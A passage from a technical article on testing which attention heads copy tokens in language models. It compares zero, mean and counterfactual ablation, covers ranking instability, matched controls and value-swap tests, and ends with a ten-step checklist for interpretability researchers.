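| Output on another task sentence | 0.828 |
| Mean over sentences with unrelated names | 0.833 |
| Best fixed value | 0.907 |

Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect reference because the replacement comes from a sentence with the same wording and still carries some information about the original. The correlations measure agreement between methods, and any method could be wrong about a particular head. But zero ablation agrees with the reference much less than the others do, so a ranking based on it alone needs checking with a second method.

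The prompts used for comparison can matter as much as the replacement value. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" alters which name is the right answer but leaves both names in place, so patching traces the signal that determines which name the name movers copy, whereas changing the names themselves traces the heads that copy them.

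Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the second "John" instead of swapping it for another name. With probability as the measure, the swap detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and the noise detected two. The noise also made head 0.10, one of Huang's five, appear to hurt performance, though it normally helps. In the noisy runs, this head largely stopped attending to the first "John", and the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John"). In normal sentences, the name movers put 0.58 on "Mary". Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism they were trying to measure, and recommend swapping in a similar word where possible.

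Sometimes two methods give different results because they measure different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows this on tiny transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained, so the right circuit is known in advance. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token. Zeroing the connection breaks the model, but replacing it with its value on another input of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make errors on these models, but recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers used the same type of ablation for the search and for the reference answer.

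Zero and mean ablation can disagree about an attention head in the same way, as they did about head 14.4 in Gemma. Both results can be right, so a list of heads is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares the procedures in seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same.

### Stable averages and unstable lists

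Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that circuit discovery is highly unstable, which seems to conflict with Huang's rank correlation of 0.974. They studied circuits made of connections between components, on three tasks and three models, including the name task in GPT-2 small. For each task they made 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, repeated the whole search on each, and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They also paraphrased the prompts, varied the strength of the corruption, and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

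For the name task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection for each sentence, and the effects varied a lot between sentences. The faster estimates that researchers use on larger models added more noise. Turning the scores into a circuit increased the variation further, and small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits.

The two results can both be right. An effect that varies widely between prompts can still have a stable average. If its standard deviation across prompts is 0.5, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. Huang's prompts were also nearly identical in form. In addition, a rank correlation over all 144 heads barely changes when neighbours swap places, but a swap across a cutoff changes the list of selected items. If two connections score 0.101 and 0.099, a little noise can reverse which one passes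 a cutoff of 0.1.

An ablation ranking can be unreliable below the few heads with the largest effects. Bair and colleagues used a fast method that zeroes random groups of heads and estimates each head's effect by regression. They compared its top five maths heads with the top five found by removing heads one at a time. With 100 evaluations of the model, the two lists shared a third of their heads on average, and with 300 they shared about half. Two heads accounted for most of the damage in both lists. The other heads had small effects, and their order was mostly noise.

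A researcher can measure how much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts by resampling the prompts many times and counting how often each head appears on the list of top heads. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting such results. Huang used only one split of the prompts and lists that as a limitation.

### Controls that look like the selected heads

Random controls can mislead when the sets are large. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models a pattern puzzle. The model reads seven words arranged in a pattern such as A A A B A A A and has to supply the eighth, here B. Many heads attended mainly to the word that occurs only once. That word is also the answer in this pattern, so an attention-based search for copying heads would pick out these heads.

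Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of how well they matched this attention profile, and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size. With 30% of the heads gone, accuracy was 14 points higher than after random removal. When they instead removed 12.5% of the heads in order of their measured effect on the answer, accuracy was 43 points lower than after random removal. A random 30% of a model's heads will usually include some that the task depends on, while the attention ranking apparently left most of those until later. The smaller loss of accuracy at 30% is therefore weak evidence about whether the removed heads did any copying.

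Random controls can also be too easy to beat. Copying heads attend to names and write strongly at the last word, and most heads do neither, so almost any set of heads that did both might do better than a random set. Dahiya and Blondin built a harder control for the heads that copy the wrong name in Pythia models early in training. For each selected head, they looked for similar heads in the same layer, using six measurements:

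- its attention from the last word to the first mention of the repeated name
- its attention to the second mention
- its attention to the correct name
- the size of its output
- how strongly its output points towards the repeated name
- how far the value it reads at the first mention depends on which name is there

They built 200 control sets from these lookalikes and ablated each the same way as the selected heads. Because the selected heads copy the wrong name, ablating them should raise the logit difference. In the official 160-million-parameter model, it rose by 1.09 with the selected heads ablated and by no more than 0.06 with any control set ablated. In a second 160-million-parameter model that they trained separately, it rose by 0.319 with the selected heads ablated and by 0.316 with the best control set ablated. On a stricter measure that also counts an unrelated third name, at least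 one control set did better than the selected heads.

The result is convincing for the official model and marginal for the other. The number of heads in a layer also limits the matching. In the official model, layers 4 and 9 each contain four of the 21 selected heads, which leaves eight others to match them with, and the closest of those may not be very similar.

### Swapping the word that a head reads

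Controls show that the selected heads are unusual, but not what they write. A head might raise the logit of "John" because it copies "John" from earlier in the sentence, or because it responds to a repeated name in some other way. Dahiya and Blondin separated these explanations by changing what the heads read while keeping their attention on the same positions.

For example, the original sentence might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its partner might have "Tom" in place of the first "John". The model ran on the original sentence, so "John" was still repeated, but the selected heads received the partner's value vectors at the position of the first "John". If the heads copy, the logit of "Tom" should rise and that of "John" should fall. If they only respond to the repetition, they should keep favouring "John".

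| Early Pythia model | Heads changed | Change in the repeated name's logit | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

In all four models, the logits moved as they would if the heads were copying, by similar amounts in opposite directions. This is direct evidence that each set of heads copies names, although some heads in each set may do something else. A similar swap at the fourth word of Huang's prompts would test whether any of those five heads copies that word.

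Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads on one set of prompts and ranked them on another. They measured ablation effects on sentences that shared no names or sentence forms with those used to compute the replacement averages. This split is stricter than Huang's, which kept the same sentence form and pool of words.

They also tested whether a model uses all the information that can be read from its activations. In the early 160-million-parameter model, a simple linear classifier could tell from the activations at the second "John" whether the name had appeared before. Deleting more and more of this signal lowered the share of correct choices from 31.7% to 23.0%, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. If the signal had caused the model to prefer the wrong name, deleting it should have raised the share of correct choices.

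### Does a head's role carry over to another prompt?

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined whether the activity of heads that had passed several such tests carried the computation the tests seemed to indicate. The study used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. These are not copying tasks, but the reasoning applies to any claim about what a head does.

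In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of problem. A classifier could extract task information from the heads. When the normal activity of the leading head, 0.0, was restored while the model processed the question, 82% of the damage from removing that head was reversed. These results might suggest that this head carries the information about whether to add or subtract.

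Quirke tested this by copying the head's activity from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21, but copying activity from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34. The copied activity therefore carried something general about the source prompt, and the operation was at most part of it. None of the other heads that passed the repair test transferred a computation cleanly either.

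The negative results are limited, partly because Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. A failed transfer may also mean that the method can't override an explicit instruction, even if the head carries the operation. Inserting a known function vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt stated a different task.

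For a mover head, the copied word should carry over. Wang's group tested this with random tokens, and most of the name movers passed. Other heads may copy only names, or only in one kind of sentence, and a test on a single task can't distinguish these cases.

### The checks in order

The list starts with the checks that are easiest to run and that every later result depends on. The checks from the seventh onwards test whether the damage from ablation is specific to copying and whether the heads do the copying themselves, since even an accurate ranking may not establish either.

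1. Confirm that the code changes only the chosen head's output, before the output projection mixes it with the others. A ranking made by zeroing the mixture can look normal and be unrelated to the heads.
2. Check the intact model's score, and measure damage with the logit difference or log-probability. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% it can miss moderate damage.
3. Choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another, with different words and sentence forms if possible. Resample the prompts to see which heads stay on the list. This removes heads that ranked high by luck.
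4. Compare the selected heads with many random sets of the same size, matched by layer and ablated in the same way. Any large ablation does some damage, and so does almost any ablation in the first layer.
5. Repeat the ranking with a second replacement value and a second set of reference prompts. A head that ranks high only under zero ablation may be supplying a constant that later components expect.
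6. Remove the selected heads together, along with any suspected backups and suppressing heads. Single ablations miss heads that can replace one another and underrate heads whose work a suppressor partly cancels.
7. Measure the damage on other tasks, including one that uses the same words without any copying. This exposes early heads that the model needs for almost everything.
8. Measure what each head writes, using direct logit attribution and a copy score. Some heads are essential to copying because they direct other heads, and they copy nothing themselves.
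9. Compare the selected heads with others that attend to the same words and write as strongly, then swap the content that the heads read at the source word. If the output doesn't follow the swap, the heads favour the right word for some reason other than copying.
10. Test the heads on a different kind of copying, with controls that keep the answer or the task the same. This catches claims that are too broad, such as calling a head a general copier when it copies only names.
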